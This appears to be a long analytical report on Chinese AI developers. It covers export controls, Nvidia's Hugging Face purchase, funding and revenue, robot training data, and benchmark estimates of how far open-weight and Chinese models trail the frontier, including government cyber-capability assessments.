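There is much less evidence for the later steps. Most of outsiders' work on Chinese models is for Nvidia and AMD chips, which are what people outside China have. DeepInfer also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Huawei's cloud division began offering computing on Ascend 950s abroad in December 2026, according to TechNode, but it has few chips to spare.

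Supporters of the controls answer that chip supply limits China much more than software does. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck, and Liang also named production capacity as the constraint. By the Institute for Progress's figures, Huawei's 2026 output would equal only 2% to 4% of American production even if better software doubled what each chip could do. American software also keeps improving.

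On present evidence, the supporters are right about the next year or two, because software can raise the value of Huawei's chips but not their number. Huang's argument is about a later time, when Chinese factories may produce many more chips and a mature CANN would be ready for them. He also assumes that selling more Nvidia chips would have kept Chinese developers on CUDA, which is only partly plausible. Huawei started on CANN and MindSpore years before the October 2022 controls, Business Today mentions reports of Chinese quotas for domestic chips, and Beijing has held back imports of the H200. In support of Huang's assumption, Chinese companies' large orders for Nvidia's desktop cards show that they still want Nvidia hardware. Huang also has a commercial interest in selling to China.

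### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face. The price is about $12.9 billion, including roughly $1 billion to retain employees, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*. The platform has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to the Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

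Huang has promised that the platform will keep supporting models from every developer and chips from every maker. Nvidia could keep that promise and still gain an advantage. Hugging Face maintains some of the most widely used libraries for loading models, and its owner can decide which chips those libraries support first and set defaults that most users never change. Other chipmakers use the platform to test and distribute their software, and The Indian Express expects them to be less willing to do so if Nvidia owns it. Nvidia would probably also get Hugging Face's detailed download records, which could help it decide which models to optimise next.

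NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Department of Justice has asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI. The questions are part of a longer investigation of Nvidia's conduct and may lead to nothing. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* says officials also looked into Nvidia's earlier purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers.

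The purchase changes less for Chinese developers than it might appear to. Hugging Face was already subject to American law, and Nvidia has good reason to keep Chinese models on the platform because people outside China mostly run them on Nvidia chips. The larger risk is political. Nvidia warned investors that government restrictions might harm the platform, and it may be quicker to comply with a request to remove Chinese models because it needs export licences from Washington. Developers could move the weights to another site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, within days. Bringing over the users, and the chipmakers and programmers who now optimise for whatever is popular on Hugging Face, would take much longer.

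## Talent, revenue and investment

Luong argues that a popular release helps a developer attract engineers, customers and investors. This could improve the developer's position relative to its rivals, because the new employees and money go to one company, whereas any company can use a published method.

### Who works at DeepSeek

In April 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of the researchers named on five DeepSeek papers published between January 2024 and February 2025. Of the 201 people they found records for, 111 had studied and worked only in China, and 49 had spent time at an American institution, most of them for just a year.

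Most of these researchers must have joined DeepSeek before R1 made it famous in January 2025, so its fame can't explain why they came. In a July 2024 interview, Liang said that his staff were mainly recent graduates and doctoral students from leading Chinese universities, and that they could use the company's chips for experiments without asking permission. That freedom is valuable to young researchers, but a company short of chips can't easily offer it.

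Across the wider field, China's share of top researchers was also rising before the recent Chinese models became popular. The think tank MacroPolo found that the share of its top group of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, working in China rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022. Most of the leading Chinese researchers already settled in the United States stayed there. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment followed up on 100 who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one.

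DeepSeek marks authors who have left the company in its papers, and it marked only a few of the roughly 200 on the R1 paper. But that paper came out before competitors had much reason to recruit them. Openness is also hard to credit for employees staying after that, because The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports.

### Whether openness attracts researchers

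Leaders of AI laboratories have long believed that publishing helps with hiring. In a 2016 email that OpenAI later released, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment, at least in the short term. Liang said in the 2024 interview that researchers take pride in seeing others build on their work, and that openness makes a company more attractive to them.

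The best measurement of how much scientists value publishing comes from biology. In 2004, the economist Scott Stern compared job offers that the same biologists had received from different employers. Employers that let scientists publish offered about 25% less pay, which suggests that scientists will give up substantial pay for the right to publish. The study covers papers rather than model weights, and a laboratory can publish papers while keeping its weights private.

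Companies without a famous open model can also attract researchers with pay, chips and senior positions. ByteDance, which keeps its Doubao models closed, hired Wu Yonghui from Google in early 2025 to lead its AI research. Later that year, Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist, although few developers outside China used Tencent's models.

Fame can also make employees easier to poach. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek-V2, went to Xiaomi and led development of its open-weight MiMo models. Alibaba's Qwen team lost several leading members in early 2026. Hui Binyuan, who led its programming models, left for Meta in January. Junyang Lin, the team's technical lead and its best-known representative abroad, announced in March that he was stepping down, though AI-Radar calls his departure a firing. Yu Bowen, who led the later stages of training, left at about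 the same time. Chinese developers as a group lost no expertise when Luo moved to Xiaomi, but Hui took experience from the world's most widely adapted open models to an American competitor.

### Earning money from a free model

A developer that publishes its weights can still sell subscriptions for programmers and office workers, help installing a model on customers' machines, or access through its own programming interface (API). Other hosting companies can undercut its API prices, as they did with DeepSeek's models, because they don't have to recover the cost of training.

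Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, earned 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 from installing models for customers, at a gross margin of 59%. Its API roughly broke even before research costs, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026). A year later, the API supplied 86.5% of a much larger total, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). Revenue from installed models fell by about a fifth over the same period. Free weights may have contributed to this decline, since customers with enough skill can install a model themselves.

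Customers will pay a developer even when they could download its model weights for free. Z.ai raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and the number of requests still grew by 400%, according to Exame's *Na guerra da IA chinesa, Z.AI paga o preço* (2026). Few companies have the chips or staff to run such large models themselves, and the developer usually offers its newest model first.

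Moonshot AI used that head start with Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July 2026. It uploaded the weights on 27 July, so for 11 days other hosts could not offer the model independently. But Moonshot lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted the model, and on the evening of 19 July it stopped accepting new users, according to TMTPost's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？* It therefore lost customers when its reputation was attracting the most.

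Even so, Moonshot told investors that its annualised revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, had risen from $300 million in June to more than $1 billion in August. NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026* (2026) attributes the jump to K3. This is the clearest case of a release bringing money to its developer, although a closed model of the same quality and price might have earned as much or more.

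K3's licence also lets Moonshot earn from use on other companies' machines. A company that hosts the model commercially needs a separate agreement once its revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. In August, Moonshot was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about receiving 30% of their revenue from K3. At that rate, a host that sold $100 million of access would pay Moonshot $30 million, and Moonshot would need no chips to serve those customers. If Moonshot sold the same access itself and only broke even, as Z.ai's API did in early 2025, it would have no profit to put towards its next model. Such a licence solves much of the revenue problem of open release, but the host keeps the usage data.

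Alibaba can also profit from free models by renting out the computers that run them. Customers may use its cloud to run Qwen or other developers' models, such as DeepSeek. In the quarter to September 2026, Alibaba's cloud and computing revenue rose by 53% to 61 billion yuan ($9.1 billion). Alibaba (2026) credits AI products for much of the growth in sales to outside customers.

### Revenue and losses in 2026

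Chinese developers' revenue is growing quickly from a small base. The MiniMax figures come from Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026) and Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026), and DeepSeek's run rate comes from Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*. Anthropic disclosed its loss in its listing prospectus, which The Standard's *Anthropic's soaring sales, steep losses, US$600b computing deals* (2026) summarises.

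| Developer | Annual run rate | Revenue, first half of 2026 | Loss, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | $1.6 billion (August) | $142 million | $309 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over $1 billion (August) | Not published | Not published |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion (September) | Not published | Not published |
| MiniMax | $800 million (August) | $117 million | $358 million |
| OpenAI | $40 billion (mid-2026) | Not given | Not given |
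| Anthropic | $65 billion (July) | Not given | $693 million, from operations |

The four Chinese companies' run rates add up to about $4.4 billion, a fifteenth of Anthropic's. Run rates also make fast-growing companies look bigger than their actual revenue does. At its August pace, Z.ai would earn about $133 million a month, nearly as much as in the first half of the year. Analysts quoted in The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) expected revenue of 5 billion yuan for all of 2026, which implies only about $100 million a month in the second half. They evidently doubted that the August pace would last or that all of it would become revenue.

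Z.ai's and MiniMax's revenue doesn't yet cover the cost of developing their next models. Z.ai spent 2.1 billion yuan on research and development in the first half, more than twice its revenue, and MiniMax lost about $3 for every dollar it earned. Both companies' losses have fallen a great deal relative to revenue since 2025, when each was losing more than $10 for every dollar it earned.

Alibaba doesn't publish separate results for Qwen, but Exame's *A Alibaba descobriu onde a IA dá dinheiro* (2026) gives two figures that set rough limits on them. AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan ($2.7 billion) in the September quarter, but this includes computing power that customers use for other companies' models. The division that contains Alibaba's AI laboratories and apps had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan and lost 10.5 billion by the company's main measure of operating profit. Alibaba attributed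 the loss partly to the cost of inference for its Qwen app. The cloud division's profit of 8.8 billion yuan did not cover that loss, so Alibaba still relies on its other businesses and on investors to pay for its models.

Revenue from a popular open model can make a real difference to a company of DeepSeek's size, but closed developers currently fund far more computing power from their own sales. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in annual revenue has 30% left after serving its customers and spends it all on renting H100s at $3 an hour each. That would pay for about 11,400 chips running all year. Anthropic could rent about 740,000 by spending the same share of its revenue at the same price.

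### Investors and state money

Investors have provided much more money than customers have. DeepSeek refused outside money until 2026, relying on the hedge fund that Liang co-founded. Its first funding round closed in June, raising about 51 billion yuan. Liang contributed about 20 billion himself, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, according to 郑 (2026), *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*.

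Fan and Li reported in July that DeepSeek had sought at least 10 billion yuan in the second round. After the pause over Liang's leaked remarks, it raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion). 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), citing The Information, says that DeepSeek doubled its target partway through the talks, partly because the prices of Nvidia's best chips kept rising and partly because it wanted a reserve in case the AI boom ended.

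State-owned companies and funds, including China Mobile and China Telecom, supplied 27% of DeepSeek's second funding round, up from about 2% of the first. The 2% figure comes from later accounts, which contradict *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026). That article, published in May, described the government's semiconductor fund as the first round's lead investor. Most backers in both rounds invested through partnerships that gave them no votes, and Liang still owns about two-thirds of the company. China Mobile also joined a Moonshot round of more than $2 billion in May, according to *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (China Money Network, 2026).

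These investors partly replace American ones. American rules have restricted investment in Chinese AI since January 2025, and in April 2026 Chinese officials told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to get approval before accepting American capital. A Chinese developer can therefore become popular with American programmers but still struggle to raise money from American investors.

Z.ai and MiniMax instead raised money by listing in Hong Kong, on 8 and 9 January 2026. Z.ai raised HK$4.35 billion, about $560 million, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu posts 132 percent rise in annual revenue on AI boom*. Its shares rose by about 2,000% in less than six months, helped by the release of GLM-5.2 in June. In July, Z.ai's reputation enabled it to sell another $4 billion of shares in under 24 hours. The sale was worth 28 times the company's revenue for the first half of the year.

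The boom had ended by late November, when Z.ai's shares were more than 85% below their peak and MiniMax's were below their issue price, according to The Business Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026). Both companies' models were still popular, so the money that follows a good release depends heavily on investor sentiment. The sell-off also threatened the listings that Moonshot and DeepSeek planned for early 2027.

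One developer's success can also make it harder for others to raise money. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* reports that the shares of Z.ai and MiniMax fell when DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Investors feared that competitors could not match its price. For Chinese developers as a group, such losses offset part of DeepSeek's gain.

This investment may also depend little on openness. Anthropic and OpenAI have each raised more than $100 billion with closed flagship models, while DeepSeek's two rounds total about $23 billion. Investors seem to reward strong models and the prospect of sales, and open release matters mainly when it shows what a lesser-known company can do.

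### What money buys when chips are scarce

DeepSeek intends to spend its new funding on training, computing infrastructure and recruitment, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round*. Recruitment and data preparation need few chips. Computing power is harder to buy because the export controls limit supply as well as raising prices.

At the late-2025 price of about $300,000 for a server with eight H200s, $15.8 billion would have bought about 420,000 chips. After prices on the unofficial market tripled, it would have bought 140,000. If all Chinese developers raise more money while the supply of chips stays the same, they mostly bid against one another, so chips move to the company with the most money and the country's total hardly changes.

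Concentrating chips can still help China's best developer. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's advanced processors in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to 熊 in *騰訊、寧德時代領投！ DeepSeek再吸金941億 總融資或衝1170億*. If these are Ascend 950DTs, they would be equivalent to 16,000 to 20,000 GB300s for training by Cunningham's estimates, or roughly 40,000 to 50,000 H100s. That is at least twice DeepSeek's reported stock of H-series chips. If they ran as efficiently as the H100s in the earlier calculation, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about ten to twelve months, compared with two years on DeepSeek's existing stock. That is still too slow to keep up with the frontier, and DeepSeek would also have to get Huawei's training software to work at that scale.

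Money could increase the supply of chips over several years by paying for new factories. Investors in DeepSeek's second round included the chip manufacturer SMIC and the memory maker CXMT. As shareholders, they may give DeepSeek priority, which could be worth more than their cash. But neither can quickly overcome the shortages of lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory.

### Closed flagships

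Some developers have decided that giving away their flagship model costs them more than it brings in. Alibaba published the largest Qwen3 model in April 2025, but kept the more capable Qwen3-Max closed that September and sold access through its API. In January 2026, according to Chinese press reports cited by Cheung and Wang, Alibaba's technical team wanted to publish all the weights, while management prioritized API revenue. Cheung and Wang think the dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. Lin's resignation in March may have had similar causes, but he gave no reason when he announced it.

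Alibaba has released some recent models openly and kept others closed. In February 2026, it published the weights of Qwen3.5's 397-billion-parameter model, one of the largest it has released. According to AI-Radar, the whole Qwen 3.7 series was still closed in June, while DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax had all published recent models. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, reversed course twice. After long defending closed models, it published Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, then kept Ernie 5.0 closed that November.

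Alibaba can keep a flagship model closed without losing most of its ecosystem, because people mainly download and adapt small models. Publishing only those preserves the benefits of wide use and leaves the strongest model for paying customers, which Alibaba can sell through its large cloud business. Its decisions to keep some flagships closed suggest that it doesn't value the usage data and outside research it would gain by publishing them more than API sales.

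Smaller developers have more to gain from publishing their best models. Z.ai kept its flagship closed in 2024 but switched to open release after DeepSeek published R1. Li Zixuan, the company's product director, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that Z.ai realised it could become famous through open release and still earn money from its API. He also said that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". Customers who object to the API will use the weights through an American host or on their own machines. Their use builds Z.ai's reputation, but Z.ai earns nothing directly from it unless its licence requires the host to pay.

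## Data from factories and robots

Industrial data is the last of the six channels and the basis of the physical loop in the "Two Loops" thesis. Luong suggests that this loop may provide a more durable advantage than the digital loop.

### A small model on a production line

Suppose an engineer at a factory wants to use a camera to find scratched parts. The engineer downloads a small open-weight model (3 billion weights) that can process images, and fine-tunes it on 5,000 photographs of good and scratched parts. The model then runs on a computer beside the production line. Whenever the model has low confidence in its result for a part, the computer stores the photograph and a human inspector's verdict. After a few months, the engineer fine-tunes the model again on the larger collection, and it makes fewer mistakes.

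Each round needs very little computing power. If a photograph takes up 1,000 tokens and the training passes over the collection four times, the work comes to:

6 × 3 billion × 20 million = 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations

One H100 could do that in about 15 minutes. Training Qwen3-Max took an estimated 40 million times as many operations. The small model is also cheap to run, because it does one narrow task at one site. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who estimate that small models cost a tenth to a thirtieth as much as large ones for the routine parts of an agent's work.

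However, the engineer starts from a base model that a company like Alibaba trained on a large cluster, and the factory can't produce a better base model by itself. New data also become less useful. If a line makes 10,000 parts a day and scratches one in a thousand, the camera records about ten scratched parts a day among thousands of nearly identical good ones. The model can't learn from a scratch it misses unless somebody finds the part later.

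### The examples in "Two Loops"

Luong's main factory example is a quality-inspection system in Guangdong that saves more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. The figure comes from a marketing speech by Eric Zhao, chief marketing officer of Huawei's wireless business, summarised in Huawei's *5G-A Powers All-Scenario IoT to Enable Intelligent Connections for All* (2025). Zhao credited AI in 5G cameras with the savings and a 20% lower rate of equipment repairs. He didn't name the factory, and the summary mentions neither an open-weight model nor retraining on the cameras' pictures. The example is evidence that automated inspection can save money, but not that data from factories is used to improve open-weight models. The savings are modest, about enough to rent five H100s for a year at $3 an hour each.

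A second example, *InternVLA-M1* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025), does show how an open-weight model can help with robotics. The system follows written instructions to control robot arms. Its developers built it on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small Qwen model that processes images and text. The complete system has about 4.1 billion weights and runs on one RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. Adapting it to each part of one benchmark took about 20 hours on eight A100s. Export controls cover both chips, but a laboratory needs so few that it can probably get them.

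On a simulated test with one of Google's robots, InternVLA-M1 averaged 80.7%, compared with 66.1% for a simpler system built on the same Qwen model. The improvement came from extra training on where objects are and how to reach them. The developers used web images, public robot recordings, 244,000 simulated episodes and a few dozen hours of people steering robot arms, but no data from a fleet of robots at work.

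Luong also points to datasets from two Chinese robot makers, AgiBot and Fourier. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (Bu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,001,552 recordings of robots performing 217 tasks, 2,976 hours in all. Fourier's ActionNet contains about 30,000 recordings, or 140 hours, according to the *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026).

AgiBot and Fourier collected their data deliberately rather than from robots in ordinary use. AgiBot built a 4,000-square-metre site with copies of homes, shops, restaurants, offices and industrial workplaces, where trained operators steered about 100 robots with virtual-reality controllers or motion-capture equipment. Fourier's operators also used virtual reality. A company can collect data this way before it has sold any robots, so it doesn't need wide adoption of open-weight models to get it.

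### How much more robot data helps

In AgiBot's experiments, robots performed better as the dataset grew. In *AgiBot World Colosseo*, performance on four tasks closely followed a power law as the number of recordings rose from 9,200 to about a million. In *GE-Act 2.0* (AgiBot Research Team, 2026), the company tested a newer model on 100 tasks with unfamiliar objects and surroundings. Increasing the final-stage training data from 300 to 30,000 hours raised the success rate from 17.1% to 44.1% on one robot and from 13.4% to 31.1% on another.

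The first robot's failure rate fell from 82.9% to 55.9% with a hundred times as much data. A power law through those two points gives:

failure rate ∝ data^(−0.086)

The fit is rough, but its exponent is close to the −0.1 used earlier for text. On the fitted curve, halving the failure rate would take more than 3,000 times as much data.

The content of the recordings also matters. AgiBot's model did best at the skills that its training data covered most (a correlation of 0.80). *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) reports that the amount of data affected success much more in folding clothes than in handling fruit, because cloth can take so many shapes. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) adds that a robot can handle new objects and places well but still lack precision, which depends on data from the precise task itself. Many factories need precision most, so they would have to collect much of their own data.

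Checking training data can improve a model more than adding data does. A model trained on 236 hours of AgiBot's recordings beat one trained on about 2,000 hours from Open X-Embodiment, a collection that pools many laboratories' work. In another test, a model trained on a few hundred recordings that people had checked scored 0.18 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than one trained on a similar number of unchecked recordings. An hour of raw factory records is therefore probably less useful for training than an hour from AgiBot's site.

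One result in *GE-Act 2.0* supports Luong's argument. The second robot supplied less than 2% of the data in the final stage, yet its success rate rose by 17.7 points, so it must have learned much from recordings of other machines. If Chinese factories pooled their data, all of them might benefit.

### Sharing data between companies

Luong describes factory data as "proprietary". When a factory runs Qwen on its own computers, Alibaba receives no more data than from any other third-party use. Companies that develop general models and also run physical businesses are better placed to get such data. Xiaomi makes cars and phones as well as its MiMo models, and Meituan could train LongCat on its delivery records.

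Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in the state newspaper People's Daily in 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered", which he considered a leading obstacle to better Chinese models. Luong adds that the data security law limits how far the owners of apps such as WeChat and Alipay can share personal data with other developers. That restriction matters less for machine records, but these can reveal a company's output, methods and defect rates, which it has good reason to hide from competitors. Labelled data are also so scarce that Beijing has adopted a policy to build up the labelling industry.

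China has built institutions to deal with these problems. The Communist Party made data an official factor of production in 2020, alongside land, labour, capital and technology, and the government set up the National Data Administration in 2023. New accounting standards let companies list data as assets on their balance sheets. This gives companies a reason to organise their data, though perhaps also to charge for it. In March 2025, the administration opened a national register of public data.

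The administration has mostly reported quantities. In August 2025, it announced that China had more than 35,000 high-quality datasets totaling more than 400 petabytes. The text Alibaba used to pre-train Qwen3-Max would take up about 150 terabytes, less than a two-thousandth of that, so most of the 400 petabytes is probably images, video and sensor records. The administration also reports that Chinese-language material makes up 60% to 80% of the training data for most domestic models. Neither figure shows how much factory data companies share or whether any model improved as a result.

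AgiBot shares its recordings, but under a licence that forbids commercial use, and it kept that licence for its 2026 dataset. The developers of RLDX-1 used 275,000 of the earlier recordings for their own robot model, and *Robometer* (2026) describes a model for judging robots' performance that used about 34,000. Sharing the recordings helps robotics as a whole, including AgiBot's competitors, so it raises h as well as g.

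### American robots and vehicles

China's manufacturing base is its strongest advantage here. Policy Circle's *China’s AI strategy is built for the world beyond America* points out that China installs more industrial robots than any other country and can train AI on the data they generate. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 installations in China in 2024 and 34,000 in the United States. But most industrial robots repeat a programmed movement thousands of times a day, so their records contain little new information.

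American companies also use data from their machines to improve the models that direct them. Amazon had more than a million warehouse robots by mid-2025 and used records of their movements to train DeepFleet, a model that directs their traffic. It expected DeepFleet to cut the robots' travel time by 10%. Amazon had both the large fleet and the retraining missing from Huawei's account of Guangdong, and it didn't need to publish the model.

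Both countries also have large fleets of cars that can record data. By early 2025, Tesla's customers had driven more than 3 billion miles with its driver-assistance software, and BYD had more than 4 million cars with such systems. That January, Elon Musk complained that China would not let Tesla send training video abroad and that the United States would not let it train in China. Chinese law protects local data, as Luong argues, but American rules are also a barrier.

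The largest published data figure in this comparison for robots that handle objects is American. Two American start-ups, Physical Intelligence and Generalist, have announced how much data they used.

| Data | Country of developer | Hours | How people collected them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier ActionNet (2025) | China | About 140 | Operators steered robots |
| AgiBot World (2025) | China | 2,976 | Operators steered robots at a special site |
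| Physical Intelligence, π0 (2024) | United States | About 10,000 | Operators steered robots |
| *GE-Act 2.0*, final stage (2026) | China | 30,000 | A mixture that includes robots, simulation and public datasets |
| Generalist, GEN-0 (2025) | United States | 270,000 | Workers recorded tasks in homes, warehouses and other workplaces |

These hours are not equally useful, and companies may have more data than they announce. Still, Generalist reported nine times as many hours as AgiBot used a year later, without China's manufacturing base. Public data also come from outside China. Open X-Embodiment, which Google DeepMind organised with many universities, has grown to 2.4 million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, according to *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025). China's advantage would grow if its factories used large numbers of more flexible robots and stored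 records of what they did.

### From robots back to general models

*GE-Act 2.0* comes closest to showing how use can feed back into development, because AgiBot trained part of the model on recordings from deployed robots, among other data. That part learns to infer a movement from views of the scene before and after it. Failed attempts are as valid for this training as successful ones, and nobody has to label them. This could make a lot of operating data usable, but the reported gains come from training on the whole mix of data, so they don't show how much the deployment recordings added.

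Even so, the result was a better robot model. AgiBot trained the model's prediction and action parts from random initial values, so its data did not improve Qwen or any other general language model. Luong gives no example of factory or robot data improving a later general base model.

Robot training can even make a general model worse. Learning to predict movements changes the model's weights, which can damage its ability to handle language and images. InternVLA-M1 therefore weakens the training signal that passes from the movement part back into Qwen, by half in the example given. In 2023, Danny Driess and colleagues at Google trained language models of different sizes on robot and image data. The smallest, with 12 billion parameters, lost 87% of its performance at generating text, while the largest, with 562 billion, lost only 4%. A very large model may be able to learn from robot data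 with little damage, but training one takes the chips that export controls restrict.

Some Chinese scientists expect physical data to matter much more in future. Weinan E of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argues that progress will depend less on bigger models than on high-quality, diverse data. Mu-ming Poo, a neuroscientist at the same academy, thinks language models must interact with the physical world to develop a working picture of it. Developers also have reason to look for new data because Epoch AI estimates that they may run out of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. These arguments for physical data as a possible route to more general AI are reasonable, but a robot that succeeds at 44% of its attempts at simple tasks is far from proof that it works. Pictures of scratched parts are also unlikely to improve a model's programming or mathematics.

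Luong argues that the physical loop could give China an advantage in robotics and scientific research "even if China's leading models continue to lag". That could happen, because a factory can save money using a model far below the frontier and few advanced chips. Chinese industry would become more productive, but the gap between China's general models and the frontier would stay about the same.

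## How close to the frontier, and what explains it

Estimates from 2026 put Chinese or open-weight models 1 to 18 months behind the frontier. The size of the gap matters for the claim that feedback from wide use helps developers reach the frontier. If a developer with a twentieth of a leader's computing power is only four months behind, something besides better methods must be helping it, possibly the wide use of its models. If it is eight months or more behind, there is much less to explain.

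### Four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this index, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. From January 2023 to October 2025, the average was three months.

For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted the two models as level if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, a generous standard. The gap grows to six months if the open model's main score has to be higher.

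Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 illustrates the stricter version. It was released in April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind the frontier at release.

The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same index can therefore support an estimate of four, six or more than eight months.

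Epoch AI also gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. Closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models, and outsiders can't test or score the ones they hold back.

### Government tests of DeepSeek V4

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger gap. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro soon after its release in April and judged it about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

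CAISI compares models on a single scale by treating them like students who sit the same exam. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task from all the results together. The chance that a model solves a task is then:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI rates models on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800, while GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 14 times as high, so it should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 solves half the time.

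| Test | Can developers see the tasks? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME) | Yes | 100% | 97% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| Breaking into practice systems (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Yes | 71% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | No | 79% | 46% |

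V4 does much worse on the two private tests, as one would expect if DeepSeek had tuned it to public tests. But it is also far behind on the public hacking test, so such tuning can't fully explain the gap. Mathematics competitions are now so easy for strong models that the scores no longer separate them, and an average that includes many such tests will make a trailing model look closer to the frontier than it is.

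*How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also describes how private tests can overstate the gap. People who run these tests on Chinese models often use other companies' hosting services to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured service makes a model look worse. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 itself and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

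### One model, six estimates

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Many organisations tested it, and their results show how much the choice of test matters. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model level with GPT-5.2 overall but level with the newer Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), measured the time since a closed model first reached the same score on the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

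In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks that take many steps to attack. One of these networks has about 20 computers, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of the attack.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Comparable closed model | Gap in months |
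|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 or less |
| Artificial Analysis index, June 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| UK AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 |

UK AISI treats its simulated-network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and a model may fail through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models had gained ground by this measure. But UK AISI cautioned that its comparison covered the frontier only up to February 2026, before the large jumps in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and did not show whether open models could repeat those jumps.

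Later cyber tests suggest that they had not done so quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in July, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a test of attacks on the program that runs web scripts in Google Chrome, K3 never gained full control in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. By October, GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model on a cyber version of the ECI, six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The same page gives a gap of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

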